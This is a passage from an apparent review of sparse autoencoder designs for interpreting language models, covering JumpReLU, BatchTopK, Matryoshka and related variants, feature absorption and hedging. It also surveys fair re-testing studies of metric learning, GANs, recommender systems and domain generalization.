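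A pre-activation almost never equals θ exactly, so the team estimated the gradient from pre-activations in a narrow window around θ. They used a *straight-through estimator*, which replaces the real slope of a step with a finite, made-up one. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, and reconstruction error alone trains the encoder and decoder weights, as in a TopK SAE.

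The comparison used SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, JumpReLU increased the language model's loss less than gated SAEs did, and it matched or slightly beat TopK. It also needs no auxiliary loss and no sorting of pre-activations, so training takes less compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called this a "mild improvement" on existing methods.

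JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. There were fewer than 80 of them, less than 0.06% of the dictionary, but each can contribute to many reconstructions. The team acknowledged that gated SAEs might be nearly as accurate as an SAE can be without such latents. If so, part of JumpReLU's gain came from latents that are hard to interpret.

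### BatchTopK SAEs and a worked example

TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however much information the token carries. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal and would have preferred to fix only the average number. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, did this by keeping the *n* × *k* largest activations across a batch of *n* inputs and setting the rest to zero. The auxiliary loss is the same as in TopK.

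Suppose a batch has two tokens. Token A has pre-activations 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and token B has 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume these are the features' true strengths and the latents' directions are at right angles to each other.

| Rule | Token A | Token B | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 2.5, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.22 |
| TopK, *k* = 2 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.87 |
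| BatchTopK, *k* = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.7 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 |

L0 is 2 in every row. The ReLU SAE selects the same four latents as BatchTopK, and all its extra error comes from subtracting 0.5 from each of them. TopK doesn't shrink the activations it selects, but it must select two per token, so it drops an activation of 0.9 from token A and keeps one of 0.4 for token B. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can give three latents to token A and one to token B.

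In practice, one BatchTopK SAE activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The start-of-text marker, which carries little information, was among the tokens with very few active latents.

On GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK and damaged the language model's predictions less. It also did better than JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it damaged predictions less at *k* = 16 and more at 32 and 64. These SAEs were trained on 1 billion tokens, an eighth of what the JumpReLU team had used, so it is unclear whether the ranking would hold after longer training.

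Bussmann and colleagues also saw an advantage in letting users set the sparsity of a BatchTopK SAE in advance, whereas JumpReLU needs a search over λ. *Jumping Ahead* had already described a way to avoid that search by penalizing L0's distance from a chosen target instead of L0 itself.

### Different training methods, nearly the same encoder

The activations BatchTopK keeps for one token depend on the other tokens in the batch. If token A shares a batch with a copy of itself, the four largest values are two 3.0s and two 1.2s, and A loses the 0.9 that it kept when batched with token B. To avoid this, Bussmann and colleagues replaced BatchTopK after training with a fixed threshold, set to the smallest activation that BatchTopK kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. The resulting SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*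 (2026) also uses BatchTopK in training and a threshold afterwards.

Gated SAEs lead to the same function. Let *u* be the match between the input and the direction that a latent's two paths share. The gate is open when *u* + *b_g* is positive, and the strength is *su* + *b_m*, where *s* is the positive scale of the strength path. Multiplying the condition *u* > −*b_g* by *s* and adding *b_m* gives

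$$su + b_m > b_m - s\,b_g$$

The left side is the latent's strength, so the latent is active when its strength exceeds the threshold θ = *b_m* − *s* *b_g*. With *s* = 1, *b_m* = 0 and *b_g* = −0.7, the threshold is 0.7, and the gated encoder keeps the same four activations as JumpReLU in the example.

TopK fits the pattern less well. Gao and colleagues pointed out that, without an encoder bias, TopK is a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by input so that exactly *k* latents pass. In the example, the threshold is between 0.9 and 1.2 for token A and between 0.2 and 0.4 for token B.

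The way an SAE learns its threshold still matters. Glen Taggart's ProLU, which appeared at about the same time as the gated SAE, uses the same thresholded function as JumpReLU but estimates the gradient differently and keeps the L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues found that ProLU reconstructed less well than TopK at equal L0. Another proposal from this period, *p-annealing*, changes the penalty instead of the activation function. It penalizes the sum of $z^p$ over the latent activations $z$, and lowers *p* from 1 towards 0 during training. For an activation of 3, the penalty before weighting is 3 at *p* = 1, 1.73 at *p* = 0.5 and 1.12 at *p* = 0.1. The total penalty therefore approaches a count of active latents, while training starts with the more helpful gradients of the L1 penalty.

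In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (June 2026), Yin, Townsend and colleagues replaced the SAE's activation function with a ratio of two polynomials and let training determine its shape. All latents share this function, which adds 20 parameters to the SAE. The researchers started from published SAEs and trained them further while holding L0 roughly constant.

The gains were small when starting from JumpReLU SAEs. On Pythia-160M, the squared error fell 5%, from 0.60 to 0.57 (in units of one hundredth). On Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 0.468 to 0.464, a drop smaller than the variation between repeated runs. When starting from ReLU SAEs, the error fell by about 75% on Pythia-160M and 69% on Gemma 2 2B.

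The large gains came mainly from changing the activation function rather than from the additional training. As a control, Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure on Pythia-160M with the activation function frozen. For one ReLU SAE, the error fell only from 2.60 to 2.54, compared with 1.69 when the function could change. For a JumpReLU SAE, it fell from 1.34 to 1.33 with the function frozen and to 1.31 when it could change. Starting from ReLU, training produced a function with a smooth jump near zero, much like the jump that JumpReLU's designers had built in by hand. These results suggest that the 2024 designs had already captured most of the accuracy available from a better activation function, at least at the sparsities and on the fairly small models tested.

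All these SAEs still rebuild an activation by adding up fixed directions from a dictionary, so none of these comparisons tested whether models represent information that way. Other variants, such as Matryoshka SAEs, are meant to improve the dictionary itself.

### Were the latents easier to interpret?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the interpretability of gated and ReLU SAEs in a blinded study of latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Raters saw text on which a latent was active and judged whether it was interpretable, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Over 342 latents, gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A test of whether gated SAEs scored higher gave *p* = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the team concluded that the two designs were similarly interpretable. All the raters were members of the team or their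 colleagues, but this is less of a concern because they could not see which SAE a latent came from.

In the human study of JumpReLU, the three designs also got similar ratings. Five raters judged 405 latents, 135 each from gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Samples of this size could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points, so small gains or losses are still possible.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also had the language model Gemini Flash describe 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and then predict their activations from the descriptions. JumpReLU latents had a slightly higher average correlation between predicted and actual activations than gated ones, but scores varied far more among latents of the same design than between the two averages. Latents from an untrained SAE scored much lower, though still above zero. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to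 write the descriptions, so a high score doesn't show that a description would work on new text.

Gao and colleagues proposed several automated measures. For each of 61 classification tasks, including sentiment and language identification, they looked for the one latent that best predicted the label. TopK generally did better than ReLU. They also described latents with short text patterns and checked how well the patterns matched the latents' real activations. The patterns found over 1.5 times as large a share of these activations for TopK as for ReLU, with only slightly more false matches. They took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. But they wrote that many activations in their SAEs, especially on GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

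Their results also make it harder to say which L0 is best. When they allowed more active latents, the text patterns described the latents less well, but single latents did better on the classification tasks, and removing a latent affected fewer of the words the model might produce next. The last two trends reversed once the number of active latents came close to the number of dimensions in the model's activations. A comparison at one L0 can therefore favor a design for reasons that do not apply at another.

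Bussmann and colleagues did not measure interpretability directly, but they expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar. Yin and colleagues tested it only by checking that classifiers trained on all the latents of one SAE were as accurate as before, at 93.7%.

Better reconstruction is still valuable if the latents remain equally easy to read, because they then explain more of what a layer holds. But the gated SAE team acknowledged that human ratings might be only weakly related to whether an SAE finds the directions that affect a network's behavior or helps with practical work such as steering.

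## How did Matryoshka and related variants try to fix what the dictionary learns?

Even with the better encoders of 2024, an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately from few active latents and still learn the wrong directions. Several later variants try to correct this. The best known, the Matryoshka SAE of 2025, greatly reduces one such error, feature absorption, but it reconstructs activations slightly less accurately and tends to worsen another error, feature hedging.

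### Feature splitting

The extra base64 latents in Bricken and colleagues' wider dictionaries are a case of *feature splitting*, in which a general latent divides into narrower ones. For example, separate latents for periods, commas and question marks may replace a single punctuation latent in a wider dictionary. The punctuation direction is then present only as a component of each narrower latent's direction.

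Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". Both are easy to identify, and some users might prefer the pair. Splitting matters more to anyone who wants a definitive list of a model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained "meta-SAEs" on the decoder directions of other SAEs and found that many latents break down into combinations of simpler ones. *A is for Absorption* cites the example of a latent for Einstein, which breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Researchers call this merging of separate concepts into one latent *feature composition*.

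### Why sparsity favors absorption

*Feature absorption* differs from splitting in that the general latent survives, with gaps where a more specific latent has taken over. Suppose "mammal" is present on 10% of tokens and "pig" on 2%, and every pig token is also a mammal token. Both features have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. An SAE could represent them in two ways:

| Dictionary | Active on other mammals (8% of tokens) | Active on pigs (2% of tokens) | Active latents per token |
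|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | "mammal" | "mammal" and "pig" | 0.12 |
| Absorbed | "mammal except pig" | "pig", with the direction mammal + pig | 0.10 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, but the absorbed one needs fewer active latents and has a lower L1 penalty, 0.108λ per token compared with 0.12λ. TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty, but absorption still frees an active latent that the SAE can use to reduce its error elsewhere. So the new activation functions of 2024 did not remove the incentive for absorption.

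The incentive grows with the width of the dictionary. If every kind of mammal has its own latent, keeping an intact "mammal" latent as well raises the average number of active latents per token from 0.10 to 0.20. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) states the underlying problem formally. After splitting or absorption, the latents involved still add up to the same total, so the dictionaries have the same reconstruction error.

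Chanin and colleagues showed the effect on artificial data. They trained an SAE with four latents on sums of four perpendicular feature directions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 no longer activated when feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned the sum of the two directions. The other two latents stayed correct. Only the recovery claim fails here, because the data was constructed to satisfy the representation claim.

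### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in a real model, the team chose a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that list words with their first letters and end with a word whose first letter is missing. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations at that last word. They then compared the probes with the most similar latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, and found that no SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did.

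One latent in layer 3 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its detections are correct with how many S words it catches, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not activate on "short", and a latent that responds to variants of "short" activates instead. This second latent's direction is about a fifth as similar as the first's to the direction of a probe for "starts with S". It also activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

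The team checked that this contribution affected the model's behavior. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

They defined an *absorption rate*, the share of the probe's correct detections that another latent has absorbed. They count a case as absorption when all the main latents for a letter are inactive and a single other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, affects the answer much more than the rest. This rate probably underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent still activates weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17, because the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

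Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, but adjusting width and sparsity did not eliminate it.

Absorption counts as a fault only if the network represents the general feature separately. There is good evidence that it does so for first letters. A linear probe finds a direction for each letter, and for "short" that direction explains the latent's effect on the answer. This evidence does not automatically extend to concepts such as "mammal" or "punctuation", but later variants still rely heavily on the first-letter task. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, uses it to measure both absorption and splitting.

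### Feature hedging

A dictionary with too few latents has a different problem. When two features are correlated and the SAE has room for only one, it learns a mixture of both. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this *feature hedging*.

Suppose the SAE for mammals and pigs has a single latent. If the latent points exactly along "mammal", it misses the "pig" part of 2% of tokens, so the average squared error is 0.020. Tilting it to mammal + 0.24 pig lowers the average error to 0.015, because the improvement on pigs outweighs the small new error on other mammals. The tilted latent is active on the same tokens, so limiting the number of active latents does not prevent the tilt.

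Reconstruction error therefore causes hedging, whereas sparsity causes absorption. Hedging also doesn't require a hierarchy between features. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other.

To measure hedging in a real model, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had mixed in features that the new ones now represent, the old latents' directions should lose those components. They compared the result with a copy trained equally long without new latents, and subtracted the change expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, they found some hedging at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and far more at 4,096 and below.

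BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than SAEs with an L1 penalty. One suggested explanation is that the penalty may discourage mixing when features are positively correlated. If so, removing it fixed shrinkage but made hedging worse. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption.

### The Matryoshka objective

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted one wide dictionary that keeps its general latents. Their design borrows its name from Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the first 2,048 form a small dictionary. The first 6,144 form a larger one that contains it, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to all 65,536. Each nested dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents:

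$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_d - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

*M* is the set of five sizes, and the last term is the auxiliary loss from TopK SAEs. The SAE still has only one encoder and one decoder, and BatchTopK still selects the active latents.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "mammal" or "pig" but not both. Representing "mammal" reduces the small dictionary's error more because it appears five times as often, so "pig" ends up among the later latents.

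Suppose the "pig" latent absorbs "mammal", so that "mammal" is inactive on pig tokens. The full dictionary still reconstructs these tokens perfectly. But the smallest dictionary has nothing to represent them with, so its squared error on each is 2, instead of 1 if "mammal" had stayed active. Every nested dictionary that contains "mammal" but not "pig" has the same extra error, and the loss sums these errors. Absorption still frees one active latent, but it now lowers the total loss only if using that latent elsewhere reduces the error by more than absorption added.

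Matryoshka's protection against absorption depends on where the latents are in the dictionary. If "mammal" and "pig" are both among the first 2,048 latents, every nested dictionary contains both, and absorption adds no error.

### What Matryoshka SAEs gained and gave up

On artificial data with features arranged in a tree, a standard SAE absorbed general features into specific ones, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with only small errors. Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and kept the general one intact.

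The main comparison tested the Matryoshka SAE against six earlier designs on Gemma 2 2B, all trained on the same data in the same order. With 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. Automated interpretability scores were about the same. Matryoshka latents also had less in common with one another. In a separate comparison, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka latents' directions, versus 55% for BatchTopK.

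In return, explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. At higher L0, the language model's loss was nearly the same with either reconstruction, so the lost variance may have had little effect on the model's predictions.

Matryoshka SAEs also did better on benchmark tasks that require isolating a concept, which the nested objective does not target directly. Results were less encouraging on models trained to play board games, where researchers know many relevant features in advance, such as the state of the board, and can check whether the latents match them. Matryoshka SAEs did not recover these features better than ReLU, gated, TopK and p-annealing SAEs did. They performed about as well at low L0 and somewhat worse above 150. Bussmann and colleagues noted that 150 active latents is a lot for a chess model with only 512 dimensions, and gave more weight to their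 language-model results. Board features may also contain little hierarchy, which would leave little absorption to fix.

Other results also suggest caution about the absorption rate of 0.05. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which adds a loss based on token order, reports mean absorption scores of 0.22 and 0.25 for its Matryoshka baseline on two versions of the measure. The SAEs are different and the scores vary widely, so these results don't contradict the 0.05 rate, but absorption had clearly not disappeared.

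Hedging is the more serious complication, because the inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs. The best single latent for mammals and pigs was a mixture of the two, and a Matryoshka SAE trains its first latents under the same pressure to mix features. In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each nested dictionary's loss its own weight. Hedging adds some "pig" to the "mammal" latent's encoder direction and absorption subtracts some, so the two errors can cancel if the weight is right. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss gave a nearly perfect SAE.

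On Gemma 2 2B, they trained ten SAEs at each setting. Giving each inner dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better on several measures than either a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. But heavier inner weights did better on one benchmark task, for reasons they could not fully explain. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance the errors for every latent. Bussmann and colleagues had earlier tried weighting each dictionary in proportion to the number of latents it adds. This improved the language model's loss but increased absorption, so they kept equal weights.

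### Other changes to the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, also targeted absorption and composition, without nested dictionaries. In the mammal example, the absorbed "pig" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "mammal", while the true "pig" direction has a similarity of zero. To discourage such overlap, OrtSAE divides the latents into random blocks of 8,192, finds each latent's closest neighbor within its block, and penalizes the square of their similarity. Using blocks avoids comparing every pair in the dictionary.

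At an L0 of 70 on Gemma 2 2B, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with traditional SAEs. Explained variance was slightly below that of BatchTopK and about 2% above that of Matryoshka. Performance rose by 6% on a test of removing spurious correlations and changed little on other practical tasks. The penalty works best if the network's features are nearly at right angles. If related features in the network have similar directions, it will push the latents away from those directions.

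End-to-end SAEs address a different weakness. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a direction can matter a lot for reconstruction but very little for what the network does. They kept the L1 penalty but replaced the reconstruction error with the KL divergence, which measures how much inserting the SAE changes the model's predicted probabilities. In one comparison on GPT-2 small, a standard SAE needed 69 active latents per token and an end-to-end SAE needed 28 for almost the same increase in the model's loss.

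However, activations in later layers were quite different from the original model's, so the model may have reached the same predictions by another route. Braun and colleagues added a loss term that keeps the later activations close to the originals. The number of active latents rose to 37, still far below 69, and the model's loss increased less than with the standard SAE. Latents in both end-to-end versions were less similar to their nearest neighbors, which suggests less feature splitting. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

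Switch SAEs are meant to reduce the compute needed to train very wide dictionaries. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) divided the SAE into smaller "expert" SAEs and trained a router to choose between them for each activation. With the same training compute, Switch SAEs reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity than other designs, and their latents were equally interpretable. Some features appeared in more than one expert, which uses up part of the added width.

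Matching Pursuit SAEs, the subject of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), change the encoder to make hierarchical features easier to find. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents from the same input in one step. Matching pursuit selects the latent that fits best, subtracts its contribution, and then selects the next one to fit what remains. For instance, after it subtracts "mammal" from a pig token, only "pig" is left. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tests the method on synthetic data using code from the Matryoshka study. But this encoder is more powerful than a single layer of the language model, so it might extract features that the model itself cannot.

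Archetypal SAEs, designed for image models, are meant to make dictionaries more stable, so that separate training runs find similar directions. They require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, though a relaxed version allows small departures. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), the relaxed version with TopK found separate concepts for a rabbit's ears, body, face and paws, a finer and more orderly set than ordinary TopK produced. This example doesn't show whether the network itself uses those concepts.

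### Did the fixes question the sparsity objective or patch it?

Many of these researchers criticized the standard objective. An early forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the L1 penalty may lead an SAE to learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Braun and colleagues wrote that SAEs "focus on the wrong goal", meaning reconstruction error, and Bussmann and colleagues called sparsity an imperfect proxy for interpretability. They also judged success differently. In 2024 the main evidence for a new encoder was better reconstruction at a given L0, but Bussmann and colleagues recommended a design for its better dictionary, even though it reconstructs slightly worse.

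They concluded optimistically that absorption and similar faults come from "myopic training objectives" and may have simple solutions. The work on hedging gives this some support. Its toy models implied how adding latents to a trained SAE would change the old ones, and experiments on Gemma confirmed the prediction. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise starts from the hypothesis that a fixed set of basic features exists. It predicts that larger SAEs should recover a growing set of stable features, including features at each level of a hierarchy, and reports evidence for this in two large embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. Lakatos would count such successful predictions in the programme's favor.

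On a less generous reading, these variants keep the incentive for absorption and add a loss term to offset it. Matryoshka SAEs and OrtSAE still limit the number of active latents, and end-to-end SAEs and the two-level design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) still have an L1 penalty. Absorption therefore still saves an active latent. The additions have also needed corrections. Matryoshka training increased hedging, so Chanin and colleagues added weights to its loss terms. Korznikov and colleagues cited the hedging and the extra training time as reasons to prefer their penalty on similar directions. *C²R* (2026) then criticized that penalty for treating all latents alike, which can destroy rare features early in training, and proposed another regularizer that researchers can add to OrtSAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse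 Autoencoders* (2025) adds another procedure because nested training doesn't ensure that separate runs learn the same useful latents.

The drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is a large improvement, even if it took a patch. The researchers questioned whether sparsity and reconstruction are enough to find the right dictionary, but they mostly kept the assumption that a right dictionary of fixed directions exists, which the new objectives cannot test. Suppose a network never uses "mammal" as a feature and merely gives similar animals similar directions. A small dictionary could still reconstruct all of them fairly well with one latent along their average, so a Matryoshka SAE could learn a convincing "mammal" latent.

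## What happened when other crowded families of machine-learning methods were re-tested fairly?

By 2025, researchers had published many SAE variants and reported an improvement for nearly every one. Other areas of machine learning had reached the same point earlier, and between 2017 and 2021 several teams re-tested methods from those areas under equal conditions. Most of the reported gains shrank or disappeared, though a few survived, and well-tuned older methods often did about as well as new ones. The closest precedent for SAEs is work on disentangled representations, in which researchers also looked for the "true factors" behind data without using labels.

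### How a reality-check study works

People who invent a method usually also run the experiments that compare it with older ones, and they have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully. In a reality-check study, other researchers repeat the comparison by running a set of published methods and at least one simple, older method on the same data. For each method, they try the same number of hyperparameter settings, which are values such as the learning rate that are chosen before training. They select the best settings using validation data, and use separate test data only for the final score. They then repeat the training with different random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights among other things, and report the average and spread of the scores.

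Some teams rebuild every method in one code base with the same network, so differences in score can't come from the network. However, the shared set-up may suit some methods badly. Other teams rerun the inventors' code in the original experiment and add well-tuned simple methods for comparison. This keeps the conditions that favored the new method, but it requires the code and data to be available.

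Equal tuning also has limits, because validation scores are noisy and a long search can pick settings that scored well only by luck. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalyzed the records of several large tuning experiments. In about 10% of cases, the settings that looked best on validation data did worse on new data than the default settings or the first ones tried.

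### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to turn images into vectors, so that images of the same class, such as one species of bird, end up close together. Someone can then search for images similar to a given one, even if its class was not in the training data. Two classic training losses date from 2006. The contrastive loss pulls matching pairs of images together and pushes other pairs apart. The triplet loss compares two distances:

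$$L = \max(0,\; d_{ap} - d_{an} + m)$$

Here $d_{ap}$ is the distance from an image to another of the same class, and $d_{an}$ is its distance to an image of a different class. The loss is zero once $d_{an}$ exceeds $d_{ap}$ by the margin *m*. Researchers later proposed many replacements, often reporting accuracy more than twice that of the contrastive loss and nearly 50% above that of the triplet loss.

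Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many of these comparisons were unfair. In one widely cited 2017 paper, the new method used the ResNet50 network while its competitors used the weaker GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already finds a correct nearest neighbor for 48.7% of the images in CUB200, a standard collection of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. A researcher could therefore report a gain of more than seven points without a better loss. The code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which added two points on CUB200 according to a note in the code, but the paper did not mention this. Reported improvements over the previous best method were often only a few points, and most researchers gave no confidence intervals.

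Most researchers in the field also had no validation data. They checked accuracy on the test set at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value, so a lucky fluctuation counted as an improvement.

The classic losses looked bad partly because of one poor implementation. Some of the low scores researchers cited seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only half as many pairs as images in each training batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images. The same implementation set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Suppose an image is at distance 0.5 from its match and 0.9 from a non-matching image. With a margin of 0.1 the loss is zero, but with a margin of 1 it is 0.6, so training keeps adjusting distances that are already in the right order. Most later researchers copied the low scores instead of running the old losses themselves.

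The usual accuracy measure, Recall@1, also hid differences. It is the share of searches in which the top result is correct. If ten images match a search, a method that ranks one first and misses the other nine scores 100%, the same as a method that finds all ten. Musgrave and colleagues preferred MAP@R, which scores these two results 10% and 100%.

For their own comparison, they tested 13 losses, one of them both with and without a method for selecting informative pairs. All used the same network, image cropping and batch size. For each loss, they ran 50 rounds of automated search for good settings. In each round, they split the training classes into four parts and trained four models, each on a different three parts, with the remaining part used for validation. They then trained ten times with the best settings and measured accuracy on the test classes.

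| Data set | Before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best loss from 2016 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% (MultiSimilarity with pair selection) |
| Cars196 (cars) | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% (CosFace) |
| Stanford Online Products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% (ArcFace) |

The percentages are the share of searches whose top result was correct. On birds, no later loss beat the contrastive loss on this measure. On the other two data sets, the best later loss gained three to four points, and the confidence intervals were under half a point either way, so these gains are probably real. But an improvement from 81.8% to 85.5% is less than 5% in relative terms, far from the doubling that researchers had reported. CosFace and ArcFace also came from face recognition, a field whose losses metric-learning researchers had consistently left out of their experiments.

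Testing methods with the same settings can mislead. A loss called FastAP did poorly at the shared batch size of 32, but it performed as well as the others in an additional experiment on CUB200 with batches of 256.

Many of the original papers had also explained why the new loss should work better. Musgrave and colleagues pointed out that if a gain doesn't exist, the explanation for it must be wrong too. They placed their study among similar critiques, including a 2020 review by Davis Blalock and colleagues of network pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller. The losses remained in use. NT-Xent, which got middling results in this test, was already also used in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without human labels.

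### Image generators, recommenders and unfamiliar data

A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which produces images, with a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. After the first GAN appeared in 2014, researchers proposed many new losses for training the pair. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven losses, including two from the original GAN paper, on four data sets. For each loss and data set, they tried 100 random combinations of settings and retrained the best combination 50 times. Their main score was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better.

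Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the non-saturating loss, one of the two from 2014. A "bad" loss with a large enough search budget could also beat a "good" one with a smaller budget. But some differences were large. On photographs of faces, a later loss called WGAN-GP had an average FID of 30.0, compared with 55.0 for the non-saturating loss, while on handwritten digits WGAN-GP did much worse, with 20.3 against 6.8. Its predecessor, WGAN, had a better average than the non-saturating loss on all four data sets, though only slightly on two of them. So the results are better evidence that rankings depend on the data and the search budget than that all the losses are equally good. They also acknowledged that the differences might be larger with larger networks.

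Many of the same researchers then wrote *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018), which covered other parts of the design. By the time of *StudioGAN* (2022), a software library that can reproduce 30 existing GANs, much of the interest was in whole architectures. Its tests found clear differences between architectures. For example, StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN.

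Research on recommender systems had a more basic problem, because many new methods lost to very simple ones. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 conference papers from 2015 to 2018 that used neural networks to recommend items to users. They could reproduce only seven. They reran those with the settings their inventors had reported as best and compared them with tuned simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar histories had chosen. Six of the seven often lost to at least one simple method. On one data set, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, versus 42% for the neural method. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods lost to simple ones.

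Two of these methods show how a family can make progress and still be behind. The inventors of the newer method used Collaborative Deep Learning, published in 2015, as one of their baselines. On a collection of scientific articles, the older method placed about 5% of the relevant articles in its top 50, and the newer one about 8%. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that the newer method was always better than the older one, which they counted as progress. But a simple method that looks for articles with similar readers and content placed over 18% in its top 50. Researchers who compare new versions only with earlier ones can therefore be right about every improvement and still not notice that another approach works better.

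Domain generalization aims to make a classifier work on kinds of data absent from its training data, such as cartoons when it was trained only on photographs and other pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight specialized methods with ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the training data. They used seven data sets and 20 random combinations of settings per method, and repeated the whole study three times, including the search for settings. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. When they chose settings using data like the training data, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the specialized methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%.

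Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results they found on four data sets. They suspected that this came from a larger network, more varied image transformations and careful tuning, and noted that some specialized methods might overtake it with the same changes. A later paper, *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023), suggests that results were disappointing because most methods add a penalty to the ordinary training error, and minimizing the two together can make the ordinary error worse. It proposes instead reducing the penalty only as far as the ordinary error allows.

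### Transformers and optimizers

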